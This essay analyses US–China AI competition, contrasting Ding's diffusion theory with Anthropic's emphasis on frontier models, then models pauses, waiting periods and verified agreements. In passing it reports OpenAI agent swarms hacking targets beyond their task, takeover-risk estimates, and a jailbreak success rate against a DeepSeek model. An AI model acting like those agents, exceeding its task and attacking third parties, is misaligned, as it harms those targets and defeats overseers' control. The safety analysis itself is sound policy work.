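Ding (2023), in *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, separates "innovation capacity", the ability to invent, from "diffusion capacity", the ability to spread and adopt inventions. He grants that the two usually go together, since the inventor has a head start in using the invention and outsiders lack the practical know-how, but a country can be good at one and poor at the other. He gives the example of the Soviet Union after the Second World War. Analysts overestimated its technological strength because they looked at its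 research rather than its factories.

He also cites an estimate that 93 percent of productivity growth in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. That average includes many small countries, so it probably overstates how much the United States depends on foreign ideas. Even so, it suggests that most countries have grown richer mainly by using other people's inventions.

### Three industrial revolutions

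Ding tests the theory on three periods in which one great power overtook its rivals or seemed about to.

| Period | Who came out ahead | What the older theory stresses | What Ding stresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1780–1840 | Britain | Cotton textiles and steam | Iron machinery in many industries |
| About 1870–1914 | United States | Chemicals, steel and electrical goods | Machine tools and interchangeable parts |
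| About 1960–2000 | United States, despite Japan's challenge | Consumer electronics and memory chips | Computers throughout the economy |

In the first period, France trained excellent scientists and engineers at elite schools such as the École Polytechnique, but Britain had many more mechanics and millwrights who could build, install and repair machines. Ding thinks that having many such workers mattered more than having a few elite scientists and engineers.

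The second period is the most useful for separating the two theories. Germany led in chemistry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes, but the United States overtook Britain. American manufacturers used machine tools to make identical parts for sewing machines, farm equipment, bicycles and eventually cars. By 1907 American industry used more than twice as much machinery per worker as British or German industry. New colleges trained mechanical engineers, and engineering societies standardised screws and other parts so that one firm's methods worked in another's factory.

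In the third period, the United States remained the leading economy, even though Japanese companies came to make about half the world's semiconductors and many Americans expected Japan to overtake it. Ding argues that this was because American universities trained far more people in computer science and computers spread further through American offices, banks and shops.

Three cases are weak evidence, and each has other explanations. The United States had a huge home market and plenty of raw materials before 1914, and Japan had a financial crash in 1990. Britain in 1800 and the United States in 1990 were also leading inventors, so those two cases fit a theory based on invention almost as well as one based on wide use. But in all three cases, the decisive differences built up over decades, too slowly for a six-month lead to explain them.

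### China's "diffusion deficit"

Ding's testimony applies the theory to China, using the 2020 edition of the Global Innovation Index, a United Nations agency's ranking of countries. He sorted the index's indicators into innovation indicators, such as research spending by the top three companies, and diffusion indicators, such as links between businesses and universities. He then averaged each country's rankings in each group.

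| Average world ranking in 2020 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation capacity | 11.9 | 13.8 |
| Diffusion capacity | 26.9 | 47.2 |

China ranked almost level with the United States at inventing technology but 20 places lower at adopting it. Ding calls this a "diffusion deficit" and concludes that China is much less likely to sustain its rise than its patents and research papers suggest.

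China ranked 83rd in an international index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places below the United States. It had done very well with mobile payments and high-speed rail, but its businesses were slow to adopt industrial software, smart sensors and cloud computing (renting computing power and software over the internet). Ding wrote in ChinAI in 2026 that the share of Chinese businesses using the cloud was half the American share, even though China has large cloud providers such as Alibaba.

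The cloud figure matters because companies reach most AI models through the cloud and face similar obstacles in adopting both. ChinaTalk's *The Political Economy of China's Cloud* explains that a company needs orderly data and standard procedures to get much use from the cloud, and many Chinese firms have neither. Labour is cheap, so a manager can hire another clerk instead of buying software that might not pay off. A 2014 McKinsey report found that Chinese firms spent 2 percent of their revenue on information technology, half the global average.

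To measure AI skills, Ding counted universities that employed at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference. In 2020–21 the United States had 159 and China had 29. Collaborations between company and university researchers also produced more than twice as many AI papers in the United States as in China. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding also points to regulatory obstacles.

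This evidence is suggestive but old, and some of it is crude. An average of rankings doesn't show how far apart two countries are, because many countries with nearly equal scores may stand between them. The result also depends on how Ding sorted the indicators. By the same measure, the United States also has a deficit, of 15 places against China's 33. The count of universities is based on whether a campus has a leading researcher, which is an odd way to measure the supply of ordinary engineers. Nearly all the figures predate ChatGPT. China approved a university major in AI only in 2018, so few graduates of that major had started work when Ding collected his data.

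### Who uses AI more now

Recent figures don't show clearly whether the US or China uses AI more widely. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), a report by the security company Recorded Future, concluded that wide use would very likely decide which country benefited most from AI, but couldn't determine which used it more. Its only measure was patents on AI applications. China led in these in many industries, though a company can patent an application without ever using it.

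Survey estimates of AI use depend on the question asked and the firms included. In 2024 the software company SAS commissioned a survey of 1,600 managers worldwide about generative AI, which produces text and images. In China 83 percent said their organisations used it, against 65 percent in the United States. But 24 percent of the Americans said they had fully implemented it, against 19 percent of the Chinese. Surveys of managers at large organisations give much higher figures than surveys of all firms. The US Census Bureau's survey, which includes small businesses, found that only about 10 percent of American firms were using AI in 2025. The figure rose to about 17 percent late that year, largely because the Bureau started asking about use in any business function instead of only in producing goods and services.

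China's official targets have the same problem. In its "AI+" plan of August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets of more than 70 percent adoption of "intelligent terminals", AI agents and similar applications by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The plan covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. A terminal can be a phone or a car, so China could get a long way towards 70 percent as people replace their old phones, even if no factory changes how it works.

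In government, American military staff have quickly taken up their chat service, and Chinese local governments began installing DeepSeek's models within weeks of R1's release in early 2025. Neither fact shows how much work the models do. A fair comparison would measure the share of suitable tasks that people or agents carry out with AI and how much time or money this saves, but neither government publishes these figures.

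### China's cheap models, robots and electricity

If China does use AI more widely, low prices will probably be one reason. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) predicts that a model 90 percent as capable as the best, but far cheaper, will win in most everyday applications. Across a whole country, a small increase in use could make up for the lower capability. If the model is 10 percent less useful for each task, use has to rise by only about 11 percent, for example from 30 to 33.3 percent of suitable tasks.

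Many Chinese companies offer such models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of developers, while competition at the American frontier is mainly among three. Within 12 months of starting its MiMo series, the phone maker Xiaomi accounted for nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many models. The food delivery company Meituan released a model in June 2026 that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips, and by the end of that month the model was in OpenRouter's top three.

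OpenRouter's customers are worldwide and can switch models easily, so its traffic reflects price more than how widely AI is used in China. Anthropic says Chinese open-weight models still lag behind closed frontier models among large businesses. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but some Chinese developers have begun to keep their best models closed because open ones bring in too little money, which could slow the spread of Chinese models.

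China is further ahead in robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 industrial robots installed in China in 2024, more than half the world total, and about 34,000 in the United States. Kahl and Mitre note in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* that China also has "dark factories" that run day and night without workers. Most industrial robots repeat fixed movements and use little AI, but a factory that already has robots, sensors and people who maintain them can add better software more easily than one that relies on manual work.

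Electricity is another Chinese advantage. According to JPMorganChase, China generated 10,707 terawatt-hours in 2025, against 4,670 in the United States, and paid an average of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 18. Electricity can make up as much as 40 percent of a data centre's operating costs. At that share, paying the Chinese price, which is 56 percent lower, would cut an average American centre's operating costs by about 22 percent. The saving doesn't apply to chips, which China finds much harder to get.

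### American clouds and chips

The United States has about 54 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and China has 32, a ratio of 1.7 to 1. The ratio of AI computing power is far larger, about 9 to 1 by Parrack's estimate, because many Chinese centres lack advanced chips. JPMorganChase reports that as many as 80 percent of them may be idle, though the estimate dates from early 2025. American companies invested $490 billion in AI in 2025 and Chinese companies invested $98 billion.

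Compute matters for using AI as well as for building it, because answering millions of users over a model's lifetime can take more computing power than training it did. American firms already keep much of their data and software with Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which sell AI models on the same platforms. A company that uses one of these clouds can add a model without buying machines or moving its records. A Chinese company that uses the cloud only to host its website would have to do one or the other first.

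Politics could slow the adoption of AI in either country. Astral Codex Ten argues that China's rulers can override worries about lost jobs or copyright, while American rules may deter schools, hospitals and small firms from using AI. It cites an act that Colorado passed in 2024 to make organisations that use AI for important decisions assess it for discrimination every year. But JPMorganChase notes two Chinese rulings that employers could not lay off workers on the grounds that AI had replaced them. If that becomes the general rule, Chinese companies will have less to gain from automation.

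### A better model or wider use

Suppose countries A and B are the same size, and AI could help with tasks that take up 40 percent of all working time. In B, people use AI for 50 percent of these tasks, and it saves a quarter of the time each one takes. A's model is 20 percent more useful, so it saves 30 percent of the time, but people use it for only 30 percent of the tasks. Then

share of all working time saved = suitable share × share of tasks done with AI × time saved per task

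| | Suitable share of work | Tasks done with AI | Time saved per task | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (better model) | 40% | 30% | 30% | 3.6% |
| Country B (wider use) | 40% | 50% | 25% | 5.0% |

B gains 39 percent more from AI than A does, despite its weaker model. To match B only by improving its model, A would need one 67 percent more useful than B's (50 ÷ 30 = 1.67), which would save 42 percent of the time on each task. Alternatively, A could keep its present model and use it for 42 percent of tasks instead of 30 percent.

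The number of months this lead represents depends on how fast models become more useful. If a six-month lead gives A its 20 percent advantage, and usefulness keeps growing at that rate, A would need a lead of about 17 months to match B. A lead of six to nine months would be too short, but a lead of one to two years might be enough.

The example treats all tasks as equally valuable. But people tend to use AI first where it helps most, so B's extra tasks are probably worth less than the ones both countries already do. Suppose the value of the tasks falls in a straight line from the most valuable task to zero for the least valuable. B then still gains more than A, but only 23 percent more, and A would need a model 47 percent more useful to match B.

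### What AI has done for productivity so far

Neither wide use nor better models have yet changed the economic figures much. According to JPMorganChase, McKinsey has estimated that existing technology could in theory automate activities that take up 57 percent of American working hours. But in May 2026 the bank's analysts found that the productivity gains investors were counting on had not yet appeared in the economy as a whole, and companies in both countries were still investing more in AI than they earned from it.

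So the country with the best models hasn't yet gained a visible productivity advantage from them. Ding would expect this, because large gains from earlier general-purpose technologies took decades, and firms often had to spend money on reorganising before they saw any return. But later gains from AI could come faster, because the models of late 2026 can do much more than those that most firms have had time to build into their work.

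A short lead is also worth less when the gains from AI are small. Suppose AI adds 1 percent a year to output. A rival that follows the same path six months later will always be about half a percent poorer. If the rival instead has equally good models but uses them less, so that AI adds only 0.8 percent a year, it will be 2 percent poorer after ten years and 4 percent poorer after twenty, and the gap will keep growing as long as the shortfall in use lasts.

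The comparison changes if AI transforms the economy quickly. If AI added 20 percent a year to output, a six-month lag would leave the follower's output nearly 10 percent behind the leader's, a serious disadvantage for a great power.

### The case for the best model

Ding's critics can accept the arithmetic but reject the conclusion, because the arithmetic treats quality and use as separate. Anthropic calls model capability "a primary driver" of adoption. A manager who gave up on an unreliable model in 2024 may well come back for one that works. In the example, A overtakes B if its better model leads people to use it for 42 percent of suitable tasks, which a 20 percent improvement might do.

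AI may also need less reorganisation than electricity did. People can use a new model on the phone or computer they already have, and they don't have to rewire anything when a better version arrives. Agents could remove some of the obstacles that kept Chinese firms from using cloud computing, by sorting messy records or writing the missing software. Even the OpenAI engineers whom Ding cites only had to change how they worked, which is much easier than building a new factory.

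A stronger argument is that some tasks are possible only above a certain level of ability, and wide use of a model below that level saves no time on them. Models can also reach that level suddenly, because long jobs depend on many steps in a row and one bad step can ruin the whole job.

| Chance that each step succeeds | Jobs of 10 steps completed | Jobs of 50 steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
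| 99% | 90% | 61% |

The model in the second row is only 10 percent better at each step, but it completes more than 100 times as many of the long jobs. The real difference is smaller because agents can often notice and repair mistakes. Even so, a modest lead on a benchmark could determine whether a company can hand over a month-long project or has to check every hour's work. In the earlier example, A would match B without using AI for a larger share of suitable tasks if its model could help with 56 percent of all work instead of 40 percent.

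In the extreme case of superintelligence, China's wider use of weaker models would matter little if an American model could design technologies that made Chinese factories and drones obsolete, although those technologies would still have to be built.

Finally, a country can't use AI widely without enough chips to run it. If a shortage limited B to using AI for 36 percent of suitable tasks, A would catch up with B because its model is better. Agents make a shortage more likely, since an agent that works for hours needs far more computing than a chatbot that answers a question. China can partly make up for a shortage by using smaller models that need less computing. Foreigners who download its open-weight models run them on their own machines, which spreads Chinese AI abroad but doesn't let Chinese factories use more of it.

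The strength of these arguments depends on when AI produces large gains. If those gains are still ten years away, as Ding thinks likely, the American advantage in chips may shrink before they arrive. He warns that export controls can speed up the development of China's own chip industry, which matters more the longer AI takes to affect national power. If the gains come by 2028, China won't have time to build that industry. JPMorgan's analysts think it will take at least a decade for a Chinese company to rival the Dutch firm ASML in the machines that make chips.

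### Anthropic's four fronts

Anthropic doesn't claim that the best model is enough. Its paper on 2028 divides the competition into four "fronts":

- **Intelligence:** which countries develop the most capable models.
- **Domestic adoption:** which countries put AI to work most effectively in business and government.
- **Global distribution:** whose chips, data centres and models the rest of the world runs on.
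- **Resilience:** which countries stay politically stable while AI changes the economy.

The paper ranks intelligence first, because it expects the most capable models to change the balance of power most and to win customers at home and abroad. But it concedes that faster adoption could outweigh a better model, and it bases the worse of its two scenarios on that possibility. In that scenario, Chinese models are a few months behind in 2028, but the AI+ policies have worked, and the balance of power shifts towards China.

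That scenario is hard to reconcile with the ranking. If China can gain the advantage while trailing by a few months, then adoption decides the outcome whenever the models are close, as they have been since 2023. Intelligence matters most only if the United States can open a much wider lead, which is why so much of Anthropic's argument depends on reaching a lead of 12 to 24 months.

Anthropic's recommendations follow the ranking more than the concession. The company wants the government to tighten controls on chips, stop distillation and promote exports of American AI. It says democracies should adopt AI faster, but none of its three proposals is about how American firms or agencies would do so. Ding would spend more on community colleges and on centres that help small businesses apply AI. Kahl and Mitre propose tax credits and grants to bring AI and robots into manufacturing, and retraining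 for workers who lose their jobs.

Ding and Anthropic also disagree about how quickly China would put AI to use. Anthropic fears that China would use a good model sooner than the United States would, though it thinks having the best model matters most. Ding expects China to be slow at what he considers more important, which is wide use. If Ding is right on both points, a Chinese model that matched the best American one would threaten the United States less than Anthropic supposes.

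### What each side should expect to see

The two views fit the present figures about equally well, but they lead to different expectations for the next few years.

| Question | If the best model matters most | If wide use matters most |
|---|---|---|
| When will productivity rise? | Sharply, soon after models pass a threshold | Gradually, over a decade or more |
| Which firms will gain most? | Those with the newest models | Those that train staff and reorganise, even with older models |
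| What will customers do when a cheap model is six months behind? | Keep paying for the best | Switch, and use AI for more tasks |
| What happens to a country without the newest models? | Its industries soon fall behind | Little, if it uses older models widely |

It would be strong evidence against Ding's view if American productivity growth jumped to several times its usual rate by 2029, before most firms had retrained their staff. Evidence against Anthropic's view would be models reaching the level it expects by 2028, with economic figures still looking much as they do now several years later.

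Early evidence is mixed on whether users choose cheap models or the best ones. Developers on OpenRouter have moved to cheaper Chinese models in large numbers, while big businesses have mostly stayed with American ones. Security rules and existing contracts may explain the businesses' choice just as well as quality does.

Comparing companies within one country would be a better test than comparing the two countries' productivity, which won't give a clear answer soon because the countries differ in too many other ways, from wages to property markets. Some American firms already use Chinese open-weight models that are five or six months behind the frontier, while their competitors pay for the newest American ones. If the firms with the older models do as well as similar competitors, a lead of that length matters little in ordinary business, though it may still matter in hacking or war.

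## Spending a lead on safety or on a bargain with the rival

A leader can also use its lead to slow down. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it could spend six months making its own AI safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, he said, the United States would have to fear both that Chinese AI was unsafe and that China would use it to dominate, and it would have no good options.

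The lead in mid-2026 was five to six months, about as much as Amodei proposed to spend. But if China needs eight or nine months to catch up once the United States stops advancing, it would still need two or three more months after six months of American safety work.

Amodei thought a bigger buffer could come either from speeding up or from holding China back. Speeding up leaves less time to be careful, so he preferred to hold China back with export controls.

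### Amodei's plans for a slower pace

By September 2026, Amodei wanted to slow down without waiting for a two-year lead. His reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) were that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked targets unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

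Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Now, he argues, "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments try to coordinate with China.

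An extra year or two for safety is at least twice the American lead, so the United States couldn't safely take that long unless China slowed down too. China might slow down because it agreed to, because it lacked chips, or because slower American progress gave it less to copy.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law based on risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and a slower pace at the frontier. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better new model to improve future models, though it could use the model for other things in the meantime. Amodei still opposes a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

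Anthropic itself will try a 14-day waiting period. It has also delayed a training run, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through fog near the Grand Canyon, and had likened Amodei's first essay to slowing to 50. Häggström corrected the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

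### What these delays amount to

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how long each measure would delay two milestones. The estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
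| Waiting period of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

In the group's model, the six-week delay to a training run postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, because the company's other research continues.

Research also continues during a waiting period. Staff keep using the previous model, so the company loses only the extra help the new one would have given. This loss grows as models improve faster, which is why the second milestone is delayed more than the first. The estimates for the longer waiting period also assume it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

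A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up most of the American lead if China kept to its own schedule. It would use up less if China relies heavily on American models, since China would then be delayed too.

Most safety rules, including testing and audits, shorten a lead far less than a deliberate slowdown, which can use it up. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the concrete rules safety advocates have asked for would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent, compared with a tenfold American advantage in compute. If compute doubles every six months, losing 2 percent of it means a delay of about five days.

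It is harder to say how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland replies that making them that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate. If China insists on racing, the project wants the United States to resume research as slowly as it can without losing.

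### What a leader gets for its time

In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimated that the United States could slow down alone for at most about a year. In its example, a full-speed race carries a 75 percent risk that AI irreversibly takes over. Good regulation could cut the risk to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group is highly uncertain about these figures.

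Gan models the same example to compare ways of using the time. The model includes the danger from both countries' AI and assumes that the follower races throughout. In the middle column, the first country to finish the acceleration also ends the danger from its rival's AI, for instance by building defences. In the last column, the rival's AI remains dangerous until the rival finishes too.

| What the leader does | Risk of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if the rival's AI remains dangerous |
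|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Races, but moves compute from customers to safety research | 57% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and serves customers | 71% | 96% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Uses 5% of its compute to improve models and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Does its research with older models | 87% | 97% |

A year's pause does little good if the company merely sells more of its existing models. Moving compute from customers to safety research reduces the risk more than such a pause does, without shortening the lead. These results depend on the assumption in the middle column. If the leader can't protect itself from its rival's AI, even a well-used year barely helps.

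The last row is awkward for Amodei's proposal, because a waiting period requires doing research with older models. Considered alone, this lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75 to 68 percent. But it slows the leader most near the end of the acceleration, when models are most dangerous, and lets the follower draw close then. A cap on monthly risk does even worse, at 97 percent. Gan doesn't test Amodei's exact proposal, and a short wait would do less harm than a long one. Still, the result suggests that a waiting period is safer if China adopts it too.

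### Whether more chips make a slowdown affordable

Parrack argues that the United States has room to slow down because its real advantage over China is a lead of several years in compute, rather than a lead of a few months in research. Under this proposal, companies would use less compute for research but keep deploying AI.

With 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart and an equally good model, a leading American laboratory could use 29 percent of its compute (1 ÷ 3.5) to do research as fast as the Chinese laboratory could using all of its own. It could use the rest for safety, security and customers. The United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers as China. If each country used the equivalent of half of China's compute for research, the United States would have 17 times as much left for other uses as China would (8.5 ÷ 0.5).

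Parrack also thinks a slower pace might lose no time overall. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have misbehaved. More careful work might have prevented some of this. But Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day waiting period causes about two months of delay, so it would have to prevent most such setbacks to make up for that.

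Security is a better reason to expect a slowdown to make up for the time it loses. If China can steal a model on the day an American company finishes it, racing gives the United States no lead. The AI Futures Project thinks slowing research while rapidly improving security could leave the United States further ahead when models become superhuman.

Parrack considers three objections, and the figures in earlier sections help to judge them.

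**China might pool its compute while American companies can't.** In that case the leading American company might have only 1.5 to 2 times the compute of a Chinese national project. The company would need 50 to 67 percent of its compute to match the project's research, so it could still slow down, but by much less.

**Export controls might fail.** China would need time to buy chips and install them in data centres, so the United States would probably get more warning than if China stole a model. But the United States couldn't take back chips that China had already installed, and each new shipment would leave less time for a slowdown.

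**The United States might lose its lead by accident.** It can't see the models that Chinese companies keep to themselves, and measurements of the lag vary by a month or two even for public models. A leader that planned to stay one month ahead could already be behind. It would need a margin of several months and the ability to speed up again quickly.

Parrack's argument is sound for jobs where quantity matters, such as running many AI workers in an economy. It is weaker where a better model can do something a rival model can't. If the United States let China catch up, it would give up head starts like the seven or eight months it had with Mythos Preview. Having nine times as many AI workers wouldn't make volunteers install security fixes faster. The compute advantage also falls short of the many years that Lifland thinks safety requires.

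### How long both countries could keep a pause

An agreement with China could allow a longer pause than the United States can take alone. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27 percent risk of catastrophe, only slightly below the 29 percent after a pause by the leader alone. But a joint pause of 24 months cuts the risk to 7 percent, and one of 36 months to 2.3 percent, again assuming that the first to finish ends the danger from its rival.

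But a pause becomes harder to keep as time passes. Gan assumes that both countries stop improving their models but keep building data centres, so their compute doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating on the first day needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it waits a year, it has four times as many chips and needs 8.6 months. If it waits two years, it has 16 times as many and needs 5.7 months. The gap between the models hasn't changed, but by then the leader has less than half as long to discover the cheating and respond.

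Gan then works out when cheating would be worthwhile. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds. If inspectors catch it in time, the race resumes and it gets 1.0. With a chance *p* of getting caught in time, honesty is at least as good as cheating if

3.2 × (1 − *p*) + 1.0 × *p* ≤ 2.5

This requires a *p* of at least 32 percent. That is weak deterrence, because more than two-thirds of attempts would still succeed.

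Suppose inspectors detect cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the follower needs *w* months to catch up. The chance that they detect it in time is

*p* = 1 − e^(−*mw*)

For this to be 32 percent, *m* × *w* must be 0.383, so a shorter catch-up time requires more monitoring. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing, so *m* can't exceed 0.056. At that maximum, *w* is 6.9 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the follower can catch up faster than that, the countries would rather race than pay for enough inspectors.

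| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain left over from the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The catch-up time falls below the critical window at month 18.9, and from then on the agreement can't hold.

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration and concedes that no evidence guides some of these values, so that date is not a forecast. Changing the inputs one at a time shifts the date substantially.

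| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| The leader needs two months to restart its research | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries must also do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Spillover supplies 61% of the follower's progress instead of 81% | 8.0 |
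| Spillover supplies 41% of it | 2.5 |

The last two rows probably describe China best, because with a seventh of the leader's compute it would catch up in about 8 months, which is between the catch-up times in those rows. The agreement would last between 2.5 and 8 months. If monitoring cost half as much, it could last at least a year in the worse case and two years in the better one. Cheap and reliable inspection would therefore help an agreement more than a few extra months of lead. Limiting new data centres would also help, because growth in compute shortens the catch-up time.

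In Gan's model, the leader finishes the acceleration first even if the follower cheats undetected from the start. The leader restarts when the pause ends after 36 months and finishes at month 39.6. Cheating by the follower is therefore dangerous only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance for hacking. The example assumes that it is, because it treats the follower as having won something important once it passes the leader's frozen models.

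Two equal countries will also find it harder to agree not to seek a lead if a short one is enough to be decisive. If they have the same models and chips, a country that cheats is ahead from the first day, and its secret lead only has to last long enough to be decisive. If six months is enough, no agreement can hold at Gan's original cost of monitoring. If it takes 12 months, an agreement can last about a year, and if it takes 18, nearly two.

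### Whether a wider lead makes the leader more careful

Anthropic argues that a close race makes companies release models sooner and with less testing, and makes governments reluctant to regulate. A simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) supports this. In the model, teams compete to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

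A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity and runs from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by Δ and has chosen a safety level *s*. The second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). It will let the leader win if the second amount is at least as large, which means that

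*s* ≤ Δ / *e*

The leader can therefore afford a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the resulting risk of disaster.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

A wider lead makes the leader safer, as Anthropic says, but halving enmity helps exactly as much as doubling the lead. A policy that increased both the lead and enmity by half would make the leader no safer. Export controls might have this effect if China saw them as an attempt to keep it down permanently.

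The model also shows that a lead over China isn't enough, because what matters is the distance to the nearest rival. OpenAI was only weeks behind Anthropic when Mythos Preview appeared. Even if the United States were two years ahead of China, no American company could use that time on safety alone without losing customers to another American company. The government would have to slow them all down. Amodei made a similar point to ChinaTalk, saying that a law can bind all the Western companies but not both the United States and China.

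Evidence from real companies is less clear than the model. Anthropic points out that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of last year. CAISI found that when testers used a common trick, one of DeepSeek's models obeyed 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures show that Chinese companies have been less careful, but they don't show that a close race is the reason. In the United States, the heads of several leading companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, when the lead over China was not unusually long. The accidents that summer seem to have done more to change their minds than any shift in the lead.

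### Whether the rival would bargain

Anthropic thinks talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. In its favourable scenario for 2028, the lead gives the United States leverage to win Chinese cooperation on AI governance and trade. A country that expects to lose a race has some reason to negotiate an end to it.

However, the follower also has reasons to refuse. In Gan's game, an agreement preserves each country's share of power, which is half in the original example. If the leader would get 55 percent instead, the follower gains less from the agreement and is more tempted to cheat, so the last month in which the agreement can hold falls from 18.9 to 10.8. At 60 percent, it falls to 2.9. A wider lead thus gives the leader longer to respond to cheating, but it also gives the follower less reason to comply.

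A follower that fears domination may also attack instead of bargaining. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this is most likely when the leader can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate the follower. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming American advantage that Amodei wants.

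Ding's criticism of Anthropic in ChinAI suggests two further reasons for doubt. Export controls that widen the lead now could shorten it later if they speed up China's own chip industry. And if national power depends on using AI widely over decades, as he thinks, China loses little by being 12 to 24 months behind, so it would have little reason to make concessions.

The history of nuclear weapons also gives Anthropic's view little support. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. The two countries first agreed to limit their strategic weapons in 1972, after the Soviet arsenal had largely caught up. By then each could destroy the other, so both had something to gain from limits.

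China and the United States began talking in the autumn of 2026 without a large American lead. They moved to set up a hotline for AI incidents. The Center for American Progress urged Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side of a dialogue on AI, to discuss slowing development. A hotline requires much less trust than a pause, because neither country has to let the other's inspectors into its data centres.
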